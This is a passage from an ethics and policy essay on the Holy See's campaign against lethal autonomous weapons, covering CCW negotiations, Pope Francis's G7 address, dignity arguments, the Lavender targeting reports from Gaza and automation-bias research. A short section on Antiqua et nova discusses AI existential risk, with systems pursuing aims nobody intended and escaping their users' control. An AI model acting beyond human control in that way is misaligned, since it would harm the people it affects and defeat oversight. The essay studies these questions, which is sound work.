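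Engineers can also make autonomous weapons more predictable by stopping the software from learning after the tests, restricting the weapon to one type of target, and confining it to a small area for a short time. If a swarm's makers had tested it in streets like these and could state its error rate with some confidence, the fourth step of the argument would no longer apply to it. In a working paper for the GGE, India acknowledged legitimate legal and ethical questions but held that emerging technologies could in general improve compliance with IHL.

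The argument from unpredictability therefore justifies banning some autonomous weapons and restricting others, as the ICRC proposes. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* describes its recommendations of 12 May 2021, which gave indiscriminate effects as a reason to rule out unpredictable weapons. To justify the broader ban it wanted, the Holy See still needed its moral objection to any machine that decides to kill.

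By December 2025 some of the concern about unpredictability had entered the draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS. Under the draft, states should make sure that those in the chain of command understand a weapon's capabilities, limits and anticipated effects, including through realistic simulations. States should also review any change to an existing weapon that significantly affects how it finds and attacks targets. Such a review works for occasional software updates, but it would be hard to apply to a weapon that changes its own software during a flight, unless its makers set limits beforehand on what it could change. A duty to understand a weapon also doesn't settle how large an error a commander may accept, so two armies could run the same tests and reach opposite decisions.

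### Adequate, meaningful and consistent supervision

The Holy See submitted a working paper, *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (CCW/CONF.VI/WP.3), to the CCW's Sixth Review Conference, which met in Geneva from 13 to 17 December 2021. It is the only one of the four working papers listed for the conference by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, whose title mentions autonomous weapons. A normative framework consists of rules about what states may do, and an operational one consists of procedures that armies can follow. The Holy See was still citing the paper in a statement of 26 August 2024.

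On 15 December, Monsignor John Putzer, then in charge of the Holy See's mission in Geneva, asked the parties at the conference to open negotiations on a legally binding instrument and to observe a moratorium on developing and using LAWS in the meantime. He also called for "adequate, meaningful, and consistent" human supervision of weapon systems, and gave each adjective a distinct meaning. Zengarini (2021) reported the speech for the Vatican's news service in *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots*.

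Only adequate supervision can preserve ethical principles and ensure that an attack complies with IHL. This explains what supervision is for, but not how much of it is enough, such as whether one operator could adequately supervise fifty drones.

Putzer used "meaningful supervision" to mean that the human person must guide the research, development and use of weapons even where no specific law exists, as the Martens clause implies. This is broader than Article 36's meaningful human control over individual attacks, because it also covers research and development. An engineer choosing photographs to train a drone, for example, would have to think about the people it might mistake for soldiers. But a state could accept this principle and still allow a weapon to choose its own targets, so meaningful supervision is a weaker safeguard at the moment of attack.

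Consistent supervision comes closest to a test. Under it, a weapon must "at no time" have the "capacity to contradict" the main purpose or result set by the people in authority. The weapon must be unable to do so, even if it has behaved well so far. The Holy See had argued in 2015 that no program can absolutely guarantee this for an armed robot. If that is right, no armed robot could meet the requirement, so it amounts to a ban.

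The test is surprisingly lenient in another respect, because it protects only the commander's main purpose. The swarm that burns a bus to trap a launcher is still pursuing her purpose of destroying launchers, though by a means she would have forbidden. A version of the test that also covered every limit she had set would deal with this case. As Putzer worded the test, the case has to fall under the requirement of adequate supervision, the vaguest of the three.

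The Holy See's conditions of 2016 were more concrete than Putzer's formula. For example, an inspector could quickly check whether an operator was able to switch off a robot's autonomous mode. Putzer's formula was easier for other governments to accept, and the bishops of England and Wales later adopted it, but it is so general that most of the drafting still has to be done.

The moratorium, too, went further than the argument from unpredictability supported. It would have stopped states from developing or using any LAWS, even a relatively predictable one that attacks a single type of radar over empty sea. The Holy See could defend it as a temporary measure to keep armies from deploying new weapons while diplomats decide which ones to ban. A state that believed it was behind its rivals would have reason to object to a freeze, especially if it expected the negotiations to last for years.

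### An international organisation for artificial intelligence

Putzer also proposed an International Organization for Artificial Intelligence. It would facilitate "the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information" for peaceful uses and the common good, and ensure that every state had the right to take part. He connected the proposal with the pandemic, saying it was important to put new technologies at the service of humanity and its development.

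His wording closely follows Article IV of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information for the peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and receive access to civilian nuclear technology in return. A similar bargain might attract poorer countries that fear a weapons treaty would become a pretext for denying them AI. It would also address the inequality that Jurkovič warned about in 2018.

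The natural model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the Holy See joined in 1957, the year it was founded. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and also sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Putzer's description includes promotion but not inspection, so the organisation he proposed would complement a weapons treaty without enforcing it.

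This is a serious limitation, because knowledge shared for civilian use can end up in weapons. India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. AI is even easier to convert to military use. Software that finds earthquake survivors in drone footage can also find soldiers, and a state needs no rare material to copy it. An organisation devoted to the fullest possible exchange could spread the ability to build the weapons that the Holy See wants to ban.

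A treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify, even with inspectors. *Push to ban 'killer robots' gets a boost from the Vatican* (Sadowski, 2021) cites Robert Latiff, a retired US Air Force major general and a Catholic who teaches ethics at the University of Notre Dame. He said that a treaty is only good if somebody can verify it, and that this would be almost impossible for AI in weapons. A uranium enrichment plant is large and inspectors can weigh what goes in and out, but a remotely piloted drone may look exactly like an autonomous one, and a software update could make it autonomous after an inspection. Governments are also unlikely to let foreigners read the code of their best weapons.

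Latiff preferred to rely on existing law, above all the duty to review new weapons before using them, and on an agreement among the leading powers not to spread the technology. Both have the weakness he found in a treaty, because each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result, and nobody can easily verify that a government has not passed software to an ally. His objection therefore supports his own alternative less than it first seems to, but it is still a good reason to doubt that a ban would restrain a government determined to cheat.

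The Catholic campaigners Sadowski interviewed did not answer him directly on verification. Jonathan Frerichs of Pax Christi International, a Catholic peace organisation, pointed to the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which entered into force in January 2021 without any of the nuclear powers. His comparison suggests that a ban can be worth having as a public standard even if the strongest states stay out. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers also has no inspectors, but few armies thought they would lose a war without those weapons. By contrast, Sadowski reported that the governments leading in autonomous weapons opposed limits because they did not want to be at a disadvantage. He named the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom. A government that cannot see whether its rivals are complying has some reason to fear being at a disadvantage.

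The Vatican had tried a voluntary approach to AI in general nearly two years earlier. In February 2020 its Pontifical Academy for Life launched the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Microsoft, IBM, the UN's food agency and an Italian ministry signed it, endorsing six principles that included transparency, responsibility and reliability. Putzer's proposed organisation was considerably more ambitious, because it would have had states as members and a continuing task. Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, took the proposal to the UN General Assembly in September 2023, as The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023) reported, and the Holy See raised it again in 2026.

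### The Sixth Review Conference

Review conferences take place only every five years, and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reported that observers saw this one as an important opportunity for the GGE. Human Rights Watch's *Crunch time killer robots* (2021) described the parties' choice as either agreeing on a mandate to negotiate a new protocol or leaving the CCW to negotiate elsewhere. The GGE had met the week before without agreeing on a way forward. Putzer told the conference that the Holy See was disappointed, and Zengarini attributed the modest result to resistance from the United States, the United Kingdom and Russia.

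Zengarini wrote that most states, including the Holy See, favoured legal and moral limits on autonomy in weapons, though a government could hold that position without supporting a particular treaty. The conference gave no mandate to negotiate a protocol. It told the GGE to continue, with ten days of meetings expected in 2022, and to consider proposals and develop possible measures by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *Group of governmental experts on autonomous weapons to continue work in 2022*. Because the group needed consensus, the states that had blocked a treaty could also block its next proposals.

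Even so, 130 states had backed a legally binding instrument to prohibit or regulate autonomous weapons by May 2026, according to Human Rights Watch's *Vatican urges strict regulation of artificial intelligence in war* (2026).

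## Pope Francis's call for a ban, 2024, and the Vatican note of 2025

The Holy See's diplomats had argued against autonomous weapons for ten years before a pope made the case at length. In *Artificial Intelligence and Peace*, his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis (2023) called research on them "a cause for grave ethical concern". He took most of his reasons from the diplomats' statements in Geneva. He wrote that such weapons can never be morally responsible subjects, and that the human capacity for moral judgement is more than a collection of algorithms. He also repeated Monsignor Putzer's 2021 demand for adequate, meaningful and consistent human supervision, changing only "supervision" to "oversight".

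In the message, Francis urged states to adopt a binding treaty regulating AI in general, but he did not mention the treaty in his section on weapons or ask for a ban on autonomous weapons. He was more cautious than his diplomats, who had first proposed a prohibition in 2015. He seemed more troubled by what remote warfare does to the people who wage it, writing that operating weapons from a distance makes them less aware of the devastation and of their own responsibility for it.

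Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, quoted the message to the GGE in March 2024. According to Merlo, in *Holy See urges ethical oversight of lethal autonomous weapons*, he added that machines are objects rather than subjects, so they cannot truly think, feel or decide, and nobody can hold them accountable. In its *Statement at the opening of Working Group II on Emerging Technologies* (2024), delivered in New York a month later, the Holy See's delegation put the point in legal terms, saying that autonomous weapons are not responsible subjects able to comply with IHL. But this is true of every weapon, since only the people who use weapons can comply with the law. The delegation limited its objection to weapons that lack appropriate human control. That narrower objection is easier to defend, because without such control the users may be unable to comply either.

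### A choice and a decision

On 14 June 2024, Francis became the first pope to attend a G7 summit. He told the leaders that they urgently needed to reconsider developing and using lethal autonomous weapons, and ultimately to ban their use, starting with a commitment to greater human control. "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being," he said. The full address is in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024). He read only part of it aloud, according to the magazine America (2024), but he did read the passage on weapons, which the Italian news agency ANSA quoted in *Pope says no machine can take human life* (2024).

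Read strictly, the ban Pope Francis asked for covers only the use of autonomous weapons, so a government could build and store them without breaking it. He did want governments to reconsider development, but Archbishop Jurkovič had called in 2016 for a prohibition on both development and use.

The sentence about choosing relies on a distinction Francis drew just before it. He said a machine makes a technical choice among several possibilities, using either defined criteria or statistical inference, while people can also decide, which requires a practical evaluation. He connected this ability with *phronesis*, the Greek word for the practical wisdom that Aquinas called prudence. The Holy See's earlier texts had claimed that machines only follow rules, which fits poorly with systems that learn from examples. By including statistical inference, Francis covered those systems too, but he gave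 sceptics about human uniqueness no new reason to agree.

Francis said that no machine should ever *choose* to take a human life. If he had said *decide*, a government could have replied that, by his own account, machines never decide anything, so the real decision always belongs to whoever launched the weapon. Ruling out even the technical choice closed that loophole, but it also made the rule very broad. The rule covers a warship's gun that automatically fires at a piloted aircraft, because the gun makes that technical choice even if a captain switched it on with the enemy in sight.

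Francis also said that human dignity depends on keeping a space for human control over the choices of AI programs. He may have meant the dignity of everyone who would come to depend on machines, since he had just warned about people losing the ability to make decisions about their own lives. Or he may have meant the dignity of the people whom machines assess. Elsewhere in the address he discussed software that helps judges decide whether a prisoner may serve his sentence at home. The software estimates the risk of another crime from categories such as the type of offence, ethnic origin and credit rating. Francis said that people can change and surprise us, and that a machine cannot take this into account. In his peace message he had likewise written that respect for dignity forbids identifying a unique person with a set of data.

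Francis did not apply the prison example to war, but it is easy to do so. A weapon that matches a fighter to a target profile puts him in the prisoner's position, except that he cannot appeal.

### The wrong done to the victim

This version of the argument has a secular source, *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, by the South African lawyer Christof Heyns (2017). Heyns first asked whether autonomous weapons can comply with the law of war at least as well as people do. He proposed a kind of Turing test, in which experts look at the results of attacks and try to tell which were the work of machines. He thought perfect compliance would be too strict a standard, since soldiers fall far short of it. He then asked whether machines that pass the test should have the power of life and death over people. He answered that they should not, even if they are better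 than humans at targeting and could save many lives.

As the United Nations' expert on unlawful killings, Heyns had asked states in April 2013 to adopt national moratoria on lethal autonomous weapons, seven months before Archbishop Tomasi's first statement. He thought that fully autonomous weapons violate the rights to life and dignity but that weapons under meaningful human control do not, so he did not want to ban all autonomy in weapons.

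Campaigners also have a tactical reason to argue from human dignity. They turned many governments against landmines and cluster munitions by arguing that these weapons cannot tell civilians from soldiers. Rosert and Sauer point out in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* that the same argument makes autonomous weapons acceptable once they can tell the difference, so they advise campaigners to put human dignity first. The Holy See's argument from unpredictability is similarly weak because it would no longer apply if the weapons became predictable.

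Drawing on Heyns and Francis, one can set out the argument from dignity like this:

1. A person has a worth that others must respect, even when they may lawfully kill him.
2. To respect it, somebody has to consider him as a person before deciding that he should die.
3. A machine can match him to a profile, but it cannot consider him as a person.
4. So if a machine alone selects him, the people who sent it have wronged him, even if he was a lawful target and the strike harmed nobody else.

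Suppose a nineteen-year-old conscript is smoking beside an ammunition lorry. In one case, a drone operator watches him for four minutes, hoping he will walk away, and fires when the lorry is about to leave. In the other, software recognises his uniform and rifle and fires within a second. On this argument, only the second attack wrongs him, even though both are lawful and the same kind of missile kills him instantly in each.

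The first premise is fairly easy to accept. According to Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015), dignity is arguably more basic than the right to life, which people can lose more easily. For example, a state that may lawfully execute a murderer still may not make his death public entertainment.

The second premise is harder to defend. People can be wronged without noticing it, so the conscript may be wronged even if he notices no difference. A judge who convicts a guilty man without opening his file wrongs him, even though the verdict is right and the man may never find out.

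The argument is weaker in war because an enemy soldier has no right to anything like a trial. The law of war lets an army attack soldiers because they are soldiers, even while they sleep, without considering each one individually. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons*, finds it strange to demand for dignity's sake that only humans make decisions about killing. The comparison with a judge works better for the police, who need a reason to shoot a particular person. Heyns was writing about law enforcement when he called the use of force by unmanned systems an affront to human dignity, in a passage quoted in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018). To extend the argument to war, he needed a moral duty towards enemy soldiers that goes beyond the law of war.

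### Why a shell or a mine would be less degrading

The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher asks what makes an autonomous weapon worse in this respect than the weapons armies already use, as does the military ethicist Deane-Peter Baker in *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (The Strategy Bridge, 2018). Some existing weapons also kill people without anyone considering them as persons. An artillery crew shelling a trench ten kilometres away has never seen the men in it, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps long after the soldier who buried it has died.

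Philosophers had a similar exchange about respect. Robert Sparrow argued that autonomous weapons differ from accepted weapons because they fail to convey respect for enemy combatants, or even convey disrespect. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, argues that the two kinds of weapon do not differ in this way. Dominique Lambert had made a similar point with his comparison to napalm.

A defender can answer that somebody did decide about the men in the trench, since an officer chose to attack that position that morning and can explain why. Heyns stressed this difference when he wrote that users of autonomous weapons may be "psychologically" absent as well as physically distant, because they do not make the decision on the spot. This answer works for a drone that searches for targets across a province for hours, but not for an autonomous drone sent against the same trench by a commander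 who knows as much about the men there as the artillery officer did. It therefore depends on how much the user knows and decides at launch, which is a question about human control. Heyns could accept this because he drew his line at meaningful human control, but Francis drew his at the machine's choice, so he would need another reason to condemn the drone attack on the trench.

For mines, the Holy See can reply more simply by agreeing that they degrade their victims too. In New York in May 2025, the Holy See (2025) called for an end to the use of landmines and cluster munitions and to the deployment of explosive weapons in populated areas. Few governments could give this reply so easily. But agreeing that mines also degrade their victims makes the wrong less distinctive of autonomous weapons. According to *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, a paper from Loyola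 University New Orleans, supporters of a ban have struggled to agree on a property that all autonomous weapons and no other weapons have, and that always offends against dignity. Sharkey (2018) reviewed the dignity arguments and their critics, and thought campaigners would be wise to use several kinds of objection.

Some defenders try to distinguish autonomous weapons from landmines by the machine's lack of a mind. Haiden (2025), in *Non-conscious on conscious violence*, describes the problem as violence by something without consciousness against someone who has it, but that description also fits a landmine. Nass (2026), in the Catholic commentary *Machines must never decide over life and death*, adds that a machine with neither conscience nor an understanding of human dignity should never hold the power to kill. This focus on power comes closer to separating the two weapons, because an autonomous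 weapon sorts people into those it will kill and those it will spare, much as a ruler or a court might, while a mine just explodes when somebody steps on it.

By this standard, a mine with a sensor that stops it from exploding under children is more degrading than an ordinary mine, which kills children and soldiers alike, because the mine with the sensor sorts people. Yet almost anyone who had to live near a minefield would prefer the mine with the sensor. Sorting people may still be objectionable, but it can hardly be worse than killing them without sorting.

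Craig Hesketh's commentary in Independent Catholic News, *The Neanderthal and the Terminator*, starts from the opposite idea, that the machines embody our own will and are as merciless as we are. This is a useful warning to anyone who hopes to blame the machine, but it also helps the critics. If a weapon carries out its users' will, there is a human attitude behind the killing, whether the users thought about their enemies carefully or not at all. Hesketh's case for limits depends instead on the Catholic principle that moral reason ranks above technical reason. Under this principle, what people can build never determines what they may do with it, which is close to Heyns's distinction between his two questions.

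Dignity can also be an argument for autonomous weapons. *Human dignity and autonomous robotics*, an article in a German journal of military ethics, raises the possibility that precise weapons that kill at once would be an improvement on imprecise ones, whose victims have often died slowly and in degrading conditions. If robots spared six civilians whom soldiers would wrongly have killed, the dignity of those civilians would matter too. Shooting them would be a graver wrong than letting a machine select a combatant whom any soldier could lawfully have shot.

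Francis told the G7 that an ethical decision has to take account of values and duties as well as outcomes. This explains why counting deaths may not settle the matter, but not why the duty to have a human decide should outweigh six lives. The dignity argument therefore gives a real but limited reason for keeping a person in the decision. It is strongest against weapons that target individual people, the only kind Heyns discussed, and barely applies to a drone that destroys an unmanned radar station. It supports the ICRC's proposed prohibition on weapons that target people directly better than it supports a ban on all lethal autonomous weapons.

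### Requests in Geneva and New York

The diplomats quickly adopted the pope's words. The *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (2024), delivered in Geneva on 26 August, quoted the sentence about machines, distinguished a choice from a decision, and asked for a binding instrument, with an immediate moratorium in the meantime. Balestrero also supported the chair's plan to identify which systems are wholly or partly incompatible with IHL and to prohibit or restrict them accordingly. That plan would leave some autonomous weapons legal. He also asked the group to consider broader ethical issues, which could lengthen the list of prohibited systems, but he did not say by how much.

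He welcomed the terms "appropriate control" and "human judgement" in the draft and asked for a clearer common understanding of both. He had good reason to ask, because the second term can be read loosely. According to an American defence briefing paper of March 2026, quoted by Hesketh, human judgment over the use of force does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to employ it. An officer could make all four decisions and still leave the weapon to choose its victims, which Francis said a machine should never do.

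Balestrero also claimed that a public conscience on the subject was growing, using the French phrase *conscience publique*, which recalls the Martens clause. He cited as evidence a conference in Vienna that April and others like it. People who attend such conferences are a poor sample of the public, so this shows rising interest among diplomats and campaigners more than the views of people in general.

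In New York in autumn 2024, the Holy See strongly welcomed UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2023 recommendation that states conclude a treaty by 2026 to prohibit lethal autonomous weapons that function without human control or oversight. It also said that such weapons should be "controlled solely by humans", although by definition they select their own targets. In another statement that autumn, the Holy See urged all states to refrain from developing weapons without human control while they negotiated, saying that such weapons violate the public conscience.

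In May 2025 the Holy See dropped Guterres's qualification and supported a treaty "prohibiting lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) by 2026". Taken literally, this demand was much broader, because it would also cover autonomous weapons that a person supervises. But the delegation immediately went on to call for meaningful human control over decisions of life and death, so it had probably just shortened the familiar wording.

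Archbishop Gallagher's speech later that year supports this reading. According to Independent Catholic News' *Holy See urges moratorium on autonomous weapons at UN debate on AI*, he asked the Security Council for an immediate moratorium on developing or using LAWS, and for a binding instrument to keep life-and-death decisions under meaningful human control. He said that technology which replaces human judgement in such matters crosses "inviolable boundaries". He also warned against building AI into nuclear command and control, which would add unknown risks to a system of deterrence that the Holy See already considers morally troubling.

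### *Antiqua et nova* and "existential risk"

Between these statements, on 28 January 2025, two Vatican departments published *Antiqua et nova*, a long note on AI, with the pope's approval. The note ranks below the encyclical that Leo XIV issued the following year, but it placed the diplomats' case in a systematic account of Catholic teaching. Paragraph 99 adds an argument from just war theory that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage and so weaken the principle that a state may fight only in self-defence and as a last resort. Paragraph 100 repeats Francis's call for a ban and gives the machines' lack of moral judgement as the reason for concern. The Vatican appears to consider this lack permanent. In a footnote, it maintains that even a future AI that seemed truly intelligent would remain "functional in nature", meaning that it would perform the functions of a mind without having one.

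In paragraph 101, the Vatican wrote that it is "a small step" from machines that can kill autonomously with precision to machines capable of large-scale destruction. It said this is why some AI researchers worry that such technology poses an "existential risk", because it could act in ways that threaten the survival of entire regions or even of humanity. The Vatican itself judged that the danger "demands serious attention". It linked the danger to the Church's older concern about weapons of uncontrollable destructive power, and repeated the Second Vatican Council's call for an entirely new attitude to war. The footnotes cite Francis and the Council but none of the researchers.

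The step from autonomous weapons to the end of humanity is larger than the Vatican suggests. A drone that can find and kill one man cannot destroy a city. An army might do great damage with a hundred thousand of them, since it would no longer need an operator for each, and Zachary Kallenborn's argument that armed swarms are weapons of mass destruction gives the Vatican's claim some support. Even so, a massacre in one region would fall far short of ending humanity. Researchers who fear human extinction usually worry instead about AI systems that become more capable than people and pursue aims nobody intended, whether or not anyone has armed them. The Vatican hints at such a loss of control only when it mentions technology acting in dangerous ways, and it does not develop the idea.

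Relying on unnamed researchers, the Vatican treats the existential risk from AI as theoretical but deserving of attention. In paragraph 102, however, it says the "more immediate and pressing concern" is that people with malicious intentions will misuse the technology. It reasons that AI, like any tool, extends human power, which people have abused throughout history. Paragraph 104 discusses artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI that would match or surpass human intelligence. There the Vatican mentions the optimism of some scientists and futurists, and warns that people may turn to AI for the meaning they should seek in God.

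Francis had been more direct at the G7. Just after saying that no machine should choose to take a human life, he said that neither the users of advanced AI nor the programmers who set its original purposes would fully control whether it was used well. He thought this was even more true because AI programs would probably soon communicate directly with one another to improve their performance.

In paragraph 102, the Vatican seems most worried about misuse by terrorists, since the footnote cites Francis's warning about sophisticated weapons in the wrong hands. A defence ministry that buys autonomous weapons for its own army would not think this warning applied to it. The relevant passage for such a ministry is paragraph 103, in which the Vatican asks for "the highest levels of ethical scrutiny" whenever anyone develops or deploys AI in armaments.

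## AI-assisted targeting in recent wars: when human approval is not control

The Holy See's campaign is aimed mainly at weapons that choose their own targets. Much of the AI that armies have used in recent wars instead helps people choose targets. A decision-support system recommends a person or building to attack, an officer approves the recommendation, and a crew fires an ordinary missile. A human has formally made the decision, so these systems raise the question of how much an army must do to meet the demand for human control.

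### What Lavender did in Gaza

The best-known case is Lavender, a program that Israeli intelligence reportedly used to find targets in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation published that April with the Hebrew-language site Local Call, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with such tools during the war. They said Lavender scored almost every resident from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target, and the list of potential targets held about 37,000 people at its peak.

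Human Rights Watch (2024) thinks the program used a technique called positive unlabelled learning. Engineers give the software records of people the army already suspects and of a large population whose status is unknown. The software finds what the suspects have in common and looks for the same features in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gave examples of such features, including sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, replacing a phone every few months and often changing address. Some of these signs become less reliable in a war, because civilians also lose their phones and flee their homes.

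The officers told +972 that about two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had correctly identified 90 per cent of them. The army then let officers act on Lavender's results without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer, identified as B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly checking that the voice on the phone was a man's. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Another program, Where's Daddy?, alerted operators when a target entered his family's home, and the air force often bombed him there.

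The Israeli military denied nearly all of this. It told +972 Magazine that it had no such kill list and did not use AI to incriminate anyone. It said that its tools only assisted officers and that an analyst had to examine each target independently. A few months earlier, it had acknowledged "the use of automatic tools to produce targets at a fast pace", according to an article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

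Later research has confirmed more about the tools than about how officers used them. Human Rights Watch cites a February 2023 presentation in which Unit 8200's head of data science described a machine-learning tool for "finding new terrorists", first used in Gaza in 2021. The organisation believes this was Lavender or something built on the same technology. It also confirmed that the army had a tool that worked like Where's Daddy?, but it could not document when officers used any of these programs or what other intelligence they consulted. The evidence for hasty approvals still comes mainly from officers whom +972 did not name, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims.

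The 20-second figure is the most doubtful. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in a footnote to *What is Human in Judgment?* that early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. Citing a December 2024 *Washington Post* investigation, they write that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. B. may still have described his own work truthfully, since one officer's habits in the first weeks may not have been typical.

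### The errors and the minutes

If the reported figures are correct, an error rate of 10 per cent among 37,000 people means that 3,700 were wrongly marked. But the rate came from a sample small enough for chance to affect the result. If the sample contained 300 names, the true rate could easily have been anywhere from 6.6 to 13.4 per cent, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 people. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not death counts.

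A program can be right about nearly every civilian and still have an error rate of one in ten. Gaza had some 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 mistakes would be about one resident in 600. Because civilians far outnumber fighters, even this small rate puts thousands of civilians on the list.

The real error rate could well have been higher than 10 per cent. B. said the army lowered the threshold on days when it ran out of targets, which would normally bring in more doubtful cases. B. also said the list grew to 37,000 under such a broad definition. Another source said the engineers had included civil defence workers in the training data as Hamas operatives. A rescue worker with a similar pattern of calls could then have counted as a correct result. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, found no indication that anyone corrected the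 model while it was in use.

Checking the target's sex could not have fixed much of this. Even if half the people wrongly marked had been women, and the officers had caught every one, 1,850 men would have remained. An officer who approved fifty names a day could have known that about five were probably mistakes, but he had no way to tell which.

One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts, to review them all. At 20 minutes each, the review would take some 12,300 hours, which fifty analysts could finish in about a month. Some targets would have moved in the meantime, and 20 minutes may not be enough to establish that a man is a fighter. Still, a large army could have done far more checking than the officers described. One of them, who defended the practice, told +972 that a junior militant was not worth the manpower.

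Better identification would have prevented only part of the harm. Two of the sources said the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative. Suppose the army bombed ten homes, each containing one marked man and five relatives, and killed everyone. If nine of the men were fighters, the attacks would kill 51 civilians. A program that made no mistakes would spare the tenth household, but the other nine attacks would still kill 45 civilians. People set the limit on civilian deaths, and improving Lavender would not have changed it.

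B. himself defended the machine, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Arkin makes the same argument about anger, and B. had himself lost people on 7 October. The argument would be stronger if anyone had published the error rate of the older, slower method, in which officers assembled the evidence against each man by hand. That method also limited how many people the army could target. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the scholars Renic and Schwarz, who think the purpose of such systems is "target expansion, not refinement". A program could be as accurate as the old method and still lead to many more wrongful deaths because it supplies many more targets.

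### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People may act on its bad advice, or fail to act because it raised no alarm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) gives the example of two accidents in 2003 involving the Patriot air-defence missile, in which three people died. The system's software for tracking aircraft and telling friend from foe failed, and its crews habitually left it on automatic settings.

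People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues note that the combat system on the *Vincennes*, the warship in Arkin's example of judgement under stress, had correctly identified the airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the result.

Horowitz and Kahn tested both tendencies on about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. After five practice rounds, they did ten timed rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds for each picture. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether the adviser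 was thoroughly tested or still in training, and whether the advice was correct.

Participants changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they could. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and 16 per cent for those with the most. A little knowledge therefore seems to make people more willing to follow a machine, though the differences are modest. Half of the advice was meant to be correct, so changing an answer was not always a mistake, and the experiment is weaker evidence of overreliance on AI than of reliance in general.

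Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the American army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier experiment who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those where the advice was right, and the civilians in 9 per cent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

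This is encouraging for armies that rely on training, but it doesn't show that the training caused the difference. The cadets had volunteered, took the test three years after the civilians, and were better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of the aircraft in practice rounds, while the civilians identified 52 per cent, hardly better than guessing, which gave the civilians good reason to take advice. The gap between the groups did remain after the researchers adjusted for practice scores.

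The cadets also had two advantages over the officers +972 described. They formed their own opinion before they saw the machine's, and they had the evidence in front of them, whereas B. started from Lavender's answer and listened to a voice. If reviewers in Gaza had followed wrong advice as rarely as the cadets, they would have approved only about 300 of the 3,700 people wrongly marked, but nobody could match that rate without looking at the intelligence.

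A 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more errors of this kind with a machine that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. B. similarly said that officers had checked more carefully at first but stopped because the system was usually right.

Yet automation bias is only part of the explanation for what +972 reported. This bias leads an officer to trust a machine when he ought to check it, but the officers in Gaza said their superiors had told them they need not check. Kahn and colleagues argue more generally that if senior officers write procedures that require staff to trust an algorithm more than it deserves, the fault lies with those senior officers. Training the staff who use the algorithm would not correct it.

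### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control, because a person may lack the information or the options to influence what matters. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that people control an action if the process that produces it responds to reasons and is their own. A man whose phobia keeps him indoors while someone needs help in the street lacks this control, because he cannot act even on a reason he accepts.

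Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turn this into two conditions. A system, meaning the machine together with the people who operate it, must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

- **Tracking:** the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it. If the reasons or the facts were different, it would behave differently.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system must be able to understand what it can do and what its effects may be. That person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it.

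They illustrate tracking with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted the pictures well only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow. It was tracking the snow, and would have called a husky in snow a wolf.

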